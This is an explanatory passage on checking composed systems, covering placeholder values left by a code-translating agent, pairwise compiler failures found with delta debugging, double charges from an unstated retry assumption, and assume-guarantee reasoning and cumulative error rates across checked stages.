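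Bun's limit on filenames came from a gap of this kind. The agent that translated the code set a temporary value of 64 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real one, which was 2,048. This was acceptable if somebody finished the work, and what came later was acceptable if nothing remained unfinished. A search for such comments before the release might have found the problem.

Carlini's compiler had a related problem. Some pairs of kernel files worked when it compiled either file and GCC compiled the other, but failed when it compiled both. Testing each file alongside GCC's output had shown only that it worked with GCC's output. Checking every pair soon requires too many tests, since 1,000 files form 499,500 pairs. Carlini instead used delta debugging, which shrinks a failing set of files much as QuickCheck shrinks a failing input.

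Some assumptions concern a part that the company doesn't control. To prevent double charges, the billing service gives each charge an identifier, and the payment provider ignores any charge whose identifier it has already recorded. In the TLC model, the provider keeps identifiers forever. Suppose the real provider deletes them after 24 hours, as its documentation says, and the service keeps retrying for three days. The provider charges a card, its reply gets lost, and the connection then fails for 30 hours. When the service tries again, the customer pays twice. Both parts work as described, but the table's claim that the design excludes double charges depends on an unwritten assumption that the provider keeps identifiers for as long as the service retries.

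A rule such as "The service never retries a charge more than 24 hours after the first attempt" is easy to check once somebody writes it down. It is a safety property, so a test can look for violations and the code can block a late retry.

Two parts can also rely on each other. Suppose the billing code never sends a corrupted record as long as the storage has never returned one, and the storage never returns a corrupted record as long as the billing code has never sent one. If no record is corrupted at the start, neither part will ever pass a corrupted record to the other. This reasoning isn't circular, because each part depends only on what the other has done so far, so neither can be the first to pass one.

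The same reasoning fails for liveness. If the billing code must confirm a bill once the storage replies, and the storage must reply once the billing code confirms the bill, both can meet their specifications while waiting forever. A plan for a long task can stall the same way if two agents each wait for the other to finish.

When the checks are statistical, the chances of error also add up. If a task has ten stages, and each has at most a 5% chance of passing its check with a fault, the chance that at least one does is at most 50%, even if the faults are related. If they are independent, it is at most about 40%. To keep the total below 5% without assuming independence, the company would need to keep each stage's chance below 0.5%. The calculation covers only faults within the stages, so it would not include the lost refund.
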